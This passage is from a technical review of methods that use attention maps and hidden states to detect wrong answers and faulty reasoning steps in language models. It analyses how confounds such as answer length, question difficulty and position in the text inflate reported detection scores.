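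The two tests differ in ways that may favor Head Entropy. Ostmeier and colleagues trained on trivia alone and tested on everything, including answers cut off at the token limit, which may be easy errors to detect. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained on a mixture of trivia and mathematics and removed the 11% of trivia questions that the model left unanswered. Still, the comparison suggests that a larger summary isn't necessarily better.

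Head Entropy computes each entropy from the full row, before any compression, and this may matter more. Suppose a block of the attention map covers 47 tokens attending to 47 earlier tokens. In one head, each token puts all its weight on a different earlier token. In another, each token spreads its weight evenly over all 47. Each row's entropy is 0 in the first head and 3.85 in the second, but the block's average weight is the same in both. If Gnosis averages the block into one cell, no later step can recover the difference.

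*PAIR* (2026) scores the turns of a multi-step AI agent. It records four numbers for each head: the largest attention weight, the standard deviation of the weights, the share on earlier turns and the share on the current turn. It also tested which of these numbers are worth keeping. On ToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, the largest weight alone had an AUROC of 0.908 and the standard deviation alone had 0.749.

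The paper concludes that sharpness is of little use without information about where attention goes. But the largest weight doesn't record location either. Length may be a better explanation. For weights p₁ to pₙ that sum to 1, the standard deviation is

√(Σ pⱼ² / n − 1/n²)

If a head puts 0.7 of its attention on one token and 0.1 on each of three others, the standard deviation of its weights is 0.071 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.036 in a text of 400, even though the attention is equally concentrated in both. An agent's text grows with every turn, so the standard deviation would tend to fall even if the head's behavior stayed the same.

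### Learned encodings and graphs

A network can also learn to compress attention maps without correctness labels. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treated maps from the StarCoder2 code models as images. They hid half of each map and trained a network, AP-MAE, to fill in the missing parts. Every input had 256 tokens, so they didn't need to pool the weights. They took logarithms of the weights because a few large ones otherwise dominated the training and the network couldn't reconstruct the rest.

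AP-MAE turns each attention map into 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues grouped similar maps from each head and replaced each map with its group's number, which left 720 to 1,920 values for each prediction. They trained a classifier on these values to tell whether the model had filled a gap in Java code correctly. Half of the predictions were right, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifier was 55% to 60% accurate for several tasks, such as names and text strings, and just over 70% accurate for the ends of lines in the largest model. Assuming a bell curve, accuracies from 55% to just over 70% correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.57 to 0.77.

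These results are well below Gnosis's, though the tasks are very different. One likely reason is that AP-MAE learned to reproduce attention maps, and the features that make two maps look alike may not be the ones that separate right answers from wrong ones. It also trained only on maps from correct predictions. The classifier relied on a few heads, which differed between tasks. Out of 2,000 predictions on the end-of-line task, switching off a few of these heads corrected up to 271 more than it spoiled, so at least some of them affect the output. Switching off hundreds of heads made every correct prediction wrong.

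Several graph methods discard weak links instead of blurring all links equally. *HalluZig* (2026) averages the heads in each layer, keeps the strongest links, and tracks how the shape of the resulting graph changes from layer to layer. A strong link can survive this even in a long text, but averaging removes the record of which head produced it. For code models, *CodeTD* (2026) keeps the heads separate and reduces each map to a measure of how strongly the generated code connects to the prompt. In its example, correct code connects to the prompt more strongly than faulty code does.

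LEMON, the method of Bar-Shalom and colleagues, drops weak links and all attention within the prompt. It merges the prompt into a single point and groups the answer's tokens into windows. With two-token windows, a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer would become a graph of 101 points. The graph's size isn't fixed, because it still grows with the answer, but it leaves out the attention within the prompt that fills most of the Gnosis grid when a long document comes with a short answer.

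*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes a much smaller summary. It combines seven attention features from a few induction heads, which attend to earlier tokens in the input, with a compact summary of the hidden states. For most of these measurements, it takes the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over the answer. The extremes preserve a spike at one token that an average would hide.

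### Partial answers and sibling models

Gnosis is trained only on complete answers but also works on unfinished ones. With 40% of an answer written, its accuracy was close to its final level on both mathematics and trivia. On mathematics, it already matched an 8-billion-parameter reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a probe on the last token, both of which used the full solution. A system could therefore stop a failing attempt early or pass the question to a stronger model. However, a score this early could also reflect how hard the question is, and a running system can't locate the 40% point because the answer's final length is still unknown.

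Ghasemabadi and Niu also excluded every attempt without a valid final answer from their tests, which removed 36% of Qwen3 8B's mathematics attempts. This is reasonable for judging finished answers, because a simple program can detect a missing result. But the reported scores don't show whether Gnosis would flag solutions that run until they hit the token limit, which waste the most computation and so most need early stopping.

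The researchers also used Gnosis trained on Qwen3 1.7B to judge the answers of larger Qwen3 models. On the 4B Thinking model's answers, it scored 0.93 on mathematics, 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82 for a version trained on that model's own answers. The researchers conclude that hallucinations leave the same internal pattern in models of different sizes.

That conclusion depends on which model's internal signals Gnosis used, which the paper doesn't make clear. Hidden states in the 1.7B model have 2,048 numbers and those in the 8B model have 4,096, so a network built for one can't take the other's directly. More likely, the 1.7B model processed the larger model's written answer, and Gnosis used the 1.7B model's hidden states and attention maps. The published software could easily do this because it generates the answer first and then computes a score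 from the combined text of the prompt and answer, as the model card, *Gnosis*, shows. If the signals did come from the 1.7B model, the experiment shows that a small model's internal signals can help to judge another model's text, but not that the larger model has the same signals.

Transfer works less well between models that write differently, such as one that reasons at length and one that answers directly, though the paper gives no figures for this. Ghasemabadi and Niu don't recommend Gnosis as a judge for unrelated models. The largest model they tested had 20 billion parameters, and no independent group seems to have repeated the experiments.

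## Whether the signal tracks error or difficulty, length and familiarity

An attention statistic can rank right answers above wrong ones without responding to the mistakes themselves. Models make more errors on hard questions and on subjects that were rare in their training data, and their wrong answers are often longer than their right ones, so a statistic that tracks difficulty, familiarity or length will also predict errors. This matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer, because a statistic that tracks only difficulty would cast doubt on a correct answer to a hard question and miss a mistake on an easy one.

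### Length

Entropy over n tokens is at most log n, so longer texts allow higher values. In tests by Ostmeier and colleagues, a typical trivia question had about 26 tokens, and a typical HotpotQA prompt, which includes passages to read, had about 1,243. The maximum entropy at the end of the text is therefore about 3.3 for the trivia question and 7.1 for the HotpotQA prompt.

Length alone can produce a good AUROC. Suppose a head always spreads its attention evenly, so its entropy depends only on how much text there is. Of ten right answers, eight end at token 50 and two at token 200. Of ten wrong answers, three end at token 50 and seven at token 200. The entropy at the last token is 3.91 for the short texts and 5.30 for the long ones. If low entropy counts as a sign of a right answer, 56 of the 100 right–wrong pairs are in the correct order, 38 are ties and 6 are in the wrong order. With ties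 counting half, the AUROC is 0.75 overall but 0.5 among texts of the same length.

One remedy is to divide each entropy by log n, which gives every text in this example a score of 1 and removes the false signal. But the correction doesn't work for every head. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on an attention sink and spreads the rest evenly. Its entropy rises from 1.78 at token 50 to 2.20 at token 200, while the normalized value falls from 0.455 to 0.415. The divergence that van Dijk uses, log n minus the entropy, rises from 2.13 to 3.10. All three measures change with length, even though the head's weight is split by the same rule throughout.

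Researchers can also compare only answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector called the Latent Critic and found an AUROC of 0.955 to 0.980 in each of four length groups. The longest group ran from 174 to 854 characters, so differences in length could still affect the result within it. In the longest tenth of the texts the AUROC was 0.865, but this figure comes from only 31 examples.

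Regression is a third option. Nguyen and Salim modeled the share of attention on a false claim with two predictors, the claim's length in tokens and whether the model answered wrongly. For Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the gap in attention share between wrong and right answers shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, so claim length explained little of it. Their regression was linear, so it removed only a straight-line effect of length. For entropy, log n would be a better predictor.

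Answer length predicts errors fairly well in ordinary question answering. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested it on three question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and got AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73 from the length of a single answer. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of ten sampled answers, averaged 0.77 and 0.73 for the two models. EigenScore, which compares the model's internal states across samples, had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 with length, so it may have measured little besides length.

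The correctness labels can favor short answers too. Many studies label answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual threshold even when they were right. A detector whose score tracks answer length then looks better at finding errors than it is. On one dataset, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral-7B was 0.85 with ROUGE labels and 0.58 when a language model judged the answers.

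Length matters more when it varies more between answers. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the type of question and one other feature raised it only to 0.858. On narrow questions with uniformly short answers, the AUROC for length was 0.449.

Reasoning length may have affected the Head Entropy results. The answers were short, at 6 to 12 tokens for trivia and medicine, but the Qwen3 models first wrote 200 to 500 tokens of reasoning, and each answer token can attend to all of it. If a model reasons longer on questions it gets wrong, the tokens in its wrong answers have more text to attend to, and their entropy tends to be higher. This could help explain why the untrained average of entropy worked well for the Qwen3 models and hardly at all for Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote no such reasoning.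 Comparing entropy with reasoning length would test this.

Even when longer responses are wrong more often, a detector's scores may not depend on length. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest, but the uncertainty scores showed no consistent dependence on length.

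### Position in the text

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with position in image captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, which sometimes named objects that weren't in the picture. On average, the model attended more to the image when it named a real object than when it named an invented one. But at most positions in the caption, it attended to the image as much or more when the object was invented.

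Both findings hold because attention to the image falls as the caption grows, and invented objects tend to appear late. For example, suppose image attention early in a caption is 0.28 for real objects and 0.30 for invented ones, and late in the caption it is 0.10 for real objects and 0.12 for invented ones. If 80% of real objects but only 20% of invented ones come early, the overall averages are about 0.24 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Repetition also had an effect, because models attend more to the image when they first mention an object. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

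Attention in individual heads was still useful after Zohrabi and colleagues accounted for these effects. They trained a classifier on data rebalanced so that half the objects at each position and repetition count were invented, which prevented it from using position or repetition as a shortcut. They then combined its output with a separate estimate based on position and repetition. The full method had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.83 without attention. However, on unusual cases, with invented objects early in the caption and real ones late, it was right only 62% of the time, compared with 53% for a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

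### Predictions from the question alone

Ostmeier and colleagues also trained Head Entropy on attention maps from the question alone, taken before the model had written anything. Its AUROC averaged 0.74, compared with 0.63 for a probe on hidden states. It was 0.79 for both trivia and medicine but only 0.60 for HotpotQA. Van Dijk's divergence scored 0.77 on the prompt alone and 0.87 on the answer alone.

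These scores can't come from detecting a mistake, because the model hasn't made one yet. They could reflect difficulty, meaning how often the model fails on a question, or familiarity, meaning how well its training covered the subject. The two often coincide, but not always. Asking where an obscure footballer was born is a simple question about an unfamiliar subject. A long sum is hard even though every step is familiar. The weak result on HotpotQA fits familiarity, since the passages supply the facts and the model needs to remember less. But the passages also make up most of the prompt, so they largely determine the average entropy and may hide a signal from the question itself.

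The signal appears to get stronger with model size, from an average of 0.72 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.81 for Qwen3-32B. However, the largest model has no HotpotQA result, and HotpotQA's low scores pull down the other models' averages. The trend may therefore come from differences in the questions each model was tested on.

A score that only separates hard questions from easy ones can match Head Entropy's AUROC of 0.74. Suppose a model answers 50 hard questions and gets 20 right, and answers 50 easy ones and gets 45 right. A score that marks each question as hard or easy has an AUROC of 0.77. This score would be useful for routing, since sending the 50 hard questions to a stronger model would remove 30 of the first model's 35 errors. But it wouldn't separate the 30 wrong answers to hard questions from the 20 right ones, and it would miss all five errors on easy questions.

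Methods that use only the question can beat methods that use the answers. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question. The probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of a method that checks whether several sampled answers agree. On the two larger models, asking the model whether its own answer was true worked about as well as the probe.

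Uncertainty signals can also track difficulty when the model's answer is correct. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports that, among problems a model answered correctly, those that people found harder tended to have less stable answers, more uncertainty about meaning and longer solutions.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is right, using 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each solution's score was the share of the other solutions to the same problem that were right. The score didn't use the solution's own text, and its AUROC was 0.873, about as high as that of many probes on internal signals.

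### Transfer to other questions

A probe that detects errors themselves should keep working when the subject changes. In the first version of the Head Entropy paper, Ostmeier and colleagues trained probes on one collection and tested them on the others. The average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.76 for Head Entropy and from 0.86 to 0.70 for the lookback ratio.

| Model | Head Entropy, same collection | Head Entropy, other collections | Lookback ratio, same collection | Lookback ratio, other collections |
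|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Ostmeier and colleagues conclude that the spread of attention generalizes better than its location. The advantage is clear for the two smaller Qwen3 models but only 0.01 for the largest. It is 0.03 to 0.05 for the Llama models.

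A general rise in entropy on longer prompts can't explain the drop. If every score in a collection rose by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, although calibration would suffer. The link between particular heads and correctness must therefore differ between collections. For example, a probe trained on medical questions may partly learn features of the multiple-choice format, which don't help with trivia.

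The part of the signal that transfers may also reflect difficulty or length rather than error. Hard trivia questions and hard medical questions might produce similar attention patterns, and errors in both might come with longer reasoning. Probes transfer best on the Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning.

Van Dijk's probes used mostly different heads for different collections, and no head appeared in all four. Many heads appear to carry the same information, however, so probes that use different heads may still measure the same signal. No head position recurred in all three models either, which is expected because head numbers are arbitrary. The collections are all in English, so they don't show whether a probe would transfer to another language. Even wording can matter, since the AUROC of the medical hidden-state probe varied by almost 0.10 between styles of wording on the larger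 models.

### Comparison with plain baselines

A probe should also beat a classifier that uses only easily computed features of the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, made this comparison for hidden states, using mathematics solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their baseline used eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked. It had an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, compared with 0.81 for the probe on both. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04.

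The choice of classifier also mattered. A logistic regression on the same eleven features scored only 0.75 and 0.74, and the probe would have looked better against that baseline. When Subhnil and colleagues removed the effects of length, difficulty, problem source and answer form from the probe's score, its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 and 0.72.

The next table sets these results beside the attention studies that report a plain baseline.

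| Test | Plain baseline | AUROC | Internal signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama-3.2-3B (van Dijk) | Answer length | 0.64 | Attention divergence | 0.86 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.2-3B (Ostmeier and colleagues) | Average token probability | 0.68 | Head Entropy | 0.72 |
| Image captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B (Zohrabi and colleagues) | Position and repetition | 0.82 | The same, plus attention and token scores | 0.94 |
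| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B (Subhnil and colleagues) | Eleven text features | 0.77 | Hidden states | 0.81 |

The internal signal outperforms the baseline in each comparison, but its largest gain is over the weakest baseline. Van Dijk treats the length result as a sign that length doesn't explain the probe's performance. Length can't account for all of an AUROC of 0.86, but it could account for some of it. To measure how much attention adds, researchers would have to train one classifier on length and token probability and another on those features plus attention, as the caption study did with position and repetition.

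### Several answers to the same question

Sampling several answers to one question holds difficulty and familiarity constant. If some of the answers are right and others wrong, a score that depends only on the question must tie on every pair, so its AUROC within the question is exactly 0.5. Bulut splits the usual AUROC, which pools all answers, into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

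Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. The main tests of Head Entropy and attention divergence use one answer per question, so λ is 0 and the pooled figure does not measure whether the probe could separate right and wrong answers to the same question.

Sampling more answers doesn't help much unless researchers report the within-question AUROC separately. Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers to each of 100 questions. Only 400 of the 200 × 200 = 40,000 right–wrong pairs come from the same question, so λ is 0.01. Raising the within-question AUROC from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.004.

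Pooled and within-problem AUROC can differ widely. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that uses a model's internal signals after the first four tokens of a solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 pooled but 0.496 within problems. Attention probes usually work on finished answers, which contain much more evidence of a mistake than four tokens do, so this result doesn't show that they would also fail.

With more text, some signal remains. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. A probe read the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. On one set of puzzles, token confidence and simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe. But when the probe compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, it scored the right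 one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 64% and 84%. A language model fine-tuned on the same visible text did about as well. On school mathematics the test was inconclusive, partly because the model was right about 95% of the time and few questions had both right and wrong attempts.

For attention, the best evidence from comparing outputs for the same input is the gain from steering with Lookback Lens. It chose between continuations of the same summary that had the same length, so neither difficulty nor length can explain the gain. The query–key method of Obozov and colleagues also worked when comparing solutions to the same problem, though the solutions could differ in length.

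A similar test of Head Entropy would sample about eight answers to each of several thousand questions and keep the questions with both right and wrong answers. All answers to a question should go in the same set, either training or test. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) applies this kind of test to hidden states and also subtracts each problem's average from the activations before fitting the probe, which removes whatever the answers have in common. Wrong answers may still be longer than right ones, so the comparison should use pairs of similar length. An AUROC close to 0.5 would mean that Head Entropy's original 0.88 came mostly from the questions and from length, while an AUROC near 0.8 would mean that the entropies reflect something about the individual answers.

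Such a test leaves out questions the model gets wrong every time, including common misconceptions it confidently repeats. For these, researchers could correct the wrong answer and compare the attention maps of the two versions, but the model would then be processing text it didn't write.

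## From wrong answers to faulty reasoning steps

Someone checking a model's derivation needs to know whether each step is valid, as well as whether the final answer is right. Correctness labels cover only the answer, so a probe trained on them learns to classify faulty reasoning as sound whenever the answer is right.

### Right answers with faulty working

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, counted how often language models reach a right answer through faulty working. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult exam questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models checked all 237 in the same way, and the lead author settled disagreements. In 130 solutions, the answer was right and the working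 had no error. In 83 the answer was wrong, and in 24 it was right despite an error in the working.

Most of the 24 errors did little harm. In eight solutions, the model made the error while exploring an idea or repaired it before the end. Seven errors were in side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One of them was for a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "lowers", which is right because the mute adds mass, but the reason it gave was that an amplitude falls.

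The effect on a probe depends on what counts as a reasoning failure. If any false step counts, 24 of the 154 solutions labeled "right" (16%) have misleading labels, but only two do if the argument itself must be broken.

A detector that flags every solution with a false step, and no others, would have an AUROC of 0.92 when judged against final answers. This is because it gives the 24 solutions with a false step but a correct answer the same score as those with wrong answers. A detector that flags every wrong answer and nothing else would have an AUROC of 1.0 on the same test, although it misses all 24. Training on final answers therefore favors the second detector. That detector would still have an AUROC of 0.89 at finding false steps, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a detector can check reasoning.

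When a solution's answer is wrong, the label applies to the whole text, even though the steps before the first error may all be fine. Solutions with wrong answers had a median of 12.5 steps. The reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found incorrect or unphysical reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely, and corrected those they kept.

### Locating the first error

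Labels for individual steps would help, but people often disagree about where an error begins. Yeadon and colleagues found that the physicists' labels and the language models' labels agreed 96% of the time on whether the answer was right. When both found an error, they named the same step only 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed on the exact step 43% of the time and to within one step 64% of the time.

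The most obvious error may be a consequence of an earlier one. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) gives an example from an explanation of type 1 diabetes. An unsupported causal claim appears in step 2, but the text only becomes plainly wrong in step 5, where it mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells" (beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug). One automatic method identified step 5 as the source of the error. An attention statistic that spiked at step 5 would also miss the source.

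*FlashMem* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare attention directly with faulty reasoning steps. It describes a system that gives a model extra memory when the model's attention is widely spread. At each token, the system takes the last layer's attention weights, removes the attention sinks, rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1 and averages the Shannon entropy across heads. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system inserts eight vectors that condense the preceding text. The threshold is the 85th percentile of these averages on a validation set, because typical entropy varies with the model and the task.

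Hou and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to test whether entropy rises at errors. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the unaided model's solutions and reference solutions, and asked it to identify the first faulty step. They report that large entropy spikes "consistently precede or coincide with" these steps, but give no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Their analysis focused on problems that the unaided model got wrong and FlashMem got right, so it doesn't show how often entropy spikes in sound solutions.

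Coincidence could explain much of this result. About 15% of tokens should exceed FlashMem's threshold. If they were scattered at random, a 20-token step would contain at least one 96% of the time. Real spikes probably cluster, which lowers that figure, but counting spikes that come before the error raises it again. A stronger test would count how often the first faulty step has the highest entropy of any step in its solution. In a ten-step solution, that would happen one time in ten by chance.

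The judge's labels are another weakness. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight language models the correct answers to physics questions, the models located the first error exactly in 38% of faulty solutions, up from 26% without the answers. But they also flagged a step too late in the solution in 35% of cases, up from 21%. If Gemini 3 Pro also tended to choose late steps, an unrelated earlier spike would more easily count as "preceding" the error. School mathematics is much easier than these physics questions, so the judge's labels for it are probably more accurate, but confirming this would require a comparison with human labels.

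Removing the attention sinks can also hide a head's failure to find relevant words. A head that puts 0.98 of its weight on the sink and 0.01 on each of two words then has the same entropy as a head that puts 0.5 on each word.

FlashMem raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K from 65.1% to 70.1%. The gain doesn't show that the spikes mark errors, since the extra memory might help at any point. Gnosis's early predictions don't locate errors either, since they can come before the model has made its mistake.

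### How the answer draws on the reasoning

Many recent models write out long reasoning and then a short final answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied how the tokens of the answer attend to the reasoning, which they call self-reading. Their main measure is the attention centroid, the average position in the reasoning that an answer token attends to:

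y(i) = Σ (j/T) × ã(i, j)

where T is the number of reasoning tokens and ã(i, j) is the weight that answer token i gives to reasoning token j, rescaled so that the weights on the reasoning sum to 1. Suppose the reasoning has four tokens. An answer token with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a centroid of 0.40. If a later answer token has the same weights in reverse order, its centroid is 0.85, so attention has moved forward.

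In most correct solutions to GSM8K problems, the centroid moved steadily forward as the model wrote its answer. Attention also kept returning to a few important places, such as the problem's conditions and the conclusion. In most wrong solutions, attention was scattered. Three annotators sorted 200 randomly chosen R1-Distill-Llama-8B solutions according to whether they showed the orderly pattern.

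| | Orderly | Not orderly | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 159 | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 23 | 1 |

Treating a disorderly pattern as a warning would catch 23 of the 26 wrong answers on which the annotators agreed, with 12 false alarms. This is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.91. In a second sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would catch 46 of 50 errors with two false alarms. People can apparently see something useful in these attention maps, unlike the averaged image maps that Mann and colleagues studied. But if the annotators knew which answers were right, that could have influenced their decisions.

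The pattern may also partly reflect how hard the problem is. Harder problems lead to longer reasoning with more detours, and the pattern was less regular on MATH-500, the harder collection, even when the answer was right. An orderly pattern also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because an answer can restate a faulty argument in order.

Scattered attention can reveal a different failure, in which the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning. One problem leaves it unclear whether a boy had 22 cubes before or after he received some. In its reasoning, the model went back and forth between 22 and 35 and settled on 35, the reference answer, partly because 22 would make some of the given numbers unnecessary, but its final answer was wrong. Attention was spread widely over the reasoning, and its centroid moved back and forth instead of forward. Chen and colleagues say such cases are rare.

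A centroid doesn't show which reasoning step is faulty. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the attention from the answer to good and bad parts of the reasoning. But other language models had to mark those parts first, so a monitor would have to find the errors before it could use this measure.

The researchers then used their measures to steer the model. They combined the measures into one score and kept the highest-scoring 80% of right solutions and the lowest-scoring 80% of wrong ones. The difference between the two groups' average hidden states gave them a direction to add to the model's hidden states as it wrote. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 85.8% to 88.4%, the largest gain on their three main collections. Ordinary steering, which used randomly chosen right and wrong solutions, reached 87.5%, so the self-reading version added 0.9 percentage points,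 or about 12 more correct answers on some 1,300 problems. Some of that gain may come from steering the reasoning and the answer separately, which the ordinary version did not do.

### Losing contact with earlier steps and images

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, looked for failures within the reasoning. They multiplied each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the model's prediction of the current token. They then averaged these products over all token pairs between two reasoning steps to get a single measure of how strongly the later step depends on the earlier one.

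In wrong solutions, the lower layers depended more on the step the model was writing and less on the question and earlier steps. In the upper layers, the final summary depended mostly on itself and the last few steps. Correct solutions kept stronger links to earlier material. These are average differences, so they don't show how well the measure would rank individual solutions or find a faulty step.

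Step length could affect this comparison. If half of the total influence on a step comes from its own tokens, its self-dependence score is 0.5/20 = 0.025 when it has 20 tokens and 0.0125 when it has 40. Wrong solutions with shorter steps would therefore score higher even if the shares of influence were the same.

Attention to images also fades during reasoning. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) tested three vision–language models on 300 questions from each of three collections. Two annotators drew boxes around the parts of each image needed for the answer. From the start of the reasoning to the end of the answer, average attention to these parts fell by more than half in all nine combinations of model and collection, and by 91% in one.

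Some decline is inevitable, because each new token takes a share of the attention. In the two Qwen models, the boxed parts received a larger share of the attention that remained on the image. For example, if attention to the image falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the boxed share rises from 50% to 60%, attention to the boxed parts falls by 70%, from 0.20 to 0.06, even though the model's attention within the image has become more selective.

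Attention to the image faded in both right and wrong answers, so fading alone doesn't signal an error. How attention differed between right and wrong answers depended on the task. In four of the nine combinations, including all three on a dataset designed to induce hallucinations, models attended less to the image throughout wrong answers than right ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.64 to 0.77. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, models attended more to the image at the start of wrong solutions than at the start of right ones, but less later on.

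Raghu and Pandev also tested a monitor that rejects confident answers if the model paid little attention to the image. It reduced the error rate among accepted answers by up to 1.9 percentage points on expert-level science questions but raised it by up to 1.9 points on MathVista. Overall, it helped in 6 of 18 tests. A model may no longer need a diagram after copying its numbers into the reasoning, so low attention to the image is harmless in some tasks but risky in others.

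Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, compared two models that had to prove that Wren is transparent from the premises "Wren is a sterpus" and "Sterpuses are transparent". Gemma 2 9B succeeded, but GPT-2 ended its proof by repeating that Wren is a sterpus. Just before the last word, 13 of 16 heads in Gemma gave "transparent" more attention than any other token except the first. In GPT-2, four heads favored the beginning of "sterpus", the word it was about to write.

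This comparison uses a single proof, and the models differ greatly in size and training. The attention may also show only which word each model was about to copy, and it doesn't explain why GPT-2 chose the wrong one.

### Which failures could attention reveal?

The kind of mistake determines what attention can show. Suppose a shop has 40 eggs in stock at 30 cents each, and Anna buys a dozen with a voucher for 50 cents off. She pays $3.10, but a model could get this wrong in several ways.

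| Failure | Example | What attention could show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed premise | Ignores the voucher: $3.60 | Little attention to the voucher | Average differences, and errors corrected by restoring links |
| Distractor used | Charges for all 40 eggs: $11.50 | Much attention to the 40 | Average differences |
| Wrong arithmetic on the right inputs | Takes 12 × 30 as 340: $2.90 | Perhaps nothing unusual | No direct test |
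| False remembered fact | Takes a dozen as 10: $2.50 | Perhaps weak attention to "dozen" | For short factual answers, not for steps |
| Wrong method | Adds the voucher: $4.10 | Perhaps nothing unusual | Two examples with normal-looking links |

Among faulty reasoning steps, missed premises have the most support for a link to attention. Xu and colleagues' StepFlow intervention keeps a minimum share of attention on earlier material in the lower layers and carries information from each step to the next in the upper layers. They sorted the errors it corrected on two years of the AIME mathematics competition. For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 34% of the corrected errors involved a forgotten premise and 38% an intermediate result that the model failed to carry forward. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 42% and 30%. In one example, the model correctly derived the term 36 sin θ but left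 it out of the sum and answered 593 instead of 540.

These percentages don't show how common missed premises are, because StepFlow was designed to correct this kind of error. The number of errors behind them is also unclear. The two competitions have only 60 problems in total, and the DeepSeek model solved most of them without help. One of the paper's examples of a corrected answer is doubtful. The model calculates a temperature ratio of 0.833 but chooses the option listed as 0.75, which the paper marks as correct. The list of options may contain a misprint.

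*MM-OPD* (Tong, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that models use distractors. Replacing images with captions or with the code that draws them raised accuracy by 10 to 24 percentage points. Across 600 examples, when Qwen3.5-4B saw the image, its answer attended more on average to misleading statements in its reasoning than to correct ones, in every layer measured. With captions or code, it attended more to the correct ones. This compares two kinds of input rather than right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the difference would identify individual errors. Nguyen and Salim did compare right and wrong answers, and found more attention to a false claim when the model was wrong.

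However, a model may also attend to a false statement to correct it. In an example from *Thought Anchors* (2025), a model first proposed that a number needs 20 bits and later found that it needs 19. Suppressing attention showed strong links from the wrong proposal to the later sentences that noticed the discrepancy and explained the mistake. A monitor that flagged heavy attention to false statements would flag this successful correction.

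An arithmetic error may not show up in the attention maps when it happens. A model multiplying 12 by 30 can attend fully to both numbers and still write 340, because feed-forward networks process the information after attention gathers it. Later tokens might attend differently to the wrong number, for instance if the model checks it. FlashMem's entropy spikes came from arithmetic problems, but Hou and colleagues didn't separate calculation errors from other kinds.

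On questions that each asked for a single remembered fact, *Attention Satisfies* found that weak attention to a name often accompanied a wrong answer. This result may not apply to a fact recalled halfway through a long solution. A model that had learned the wrong number for "dozen" could also attend to the word normally and still make an error.

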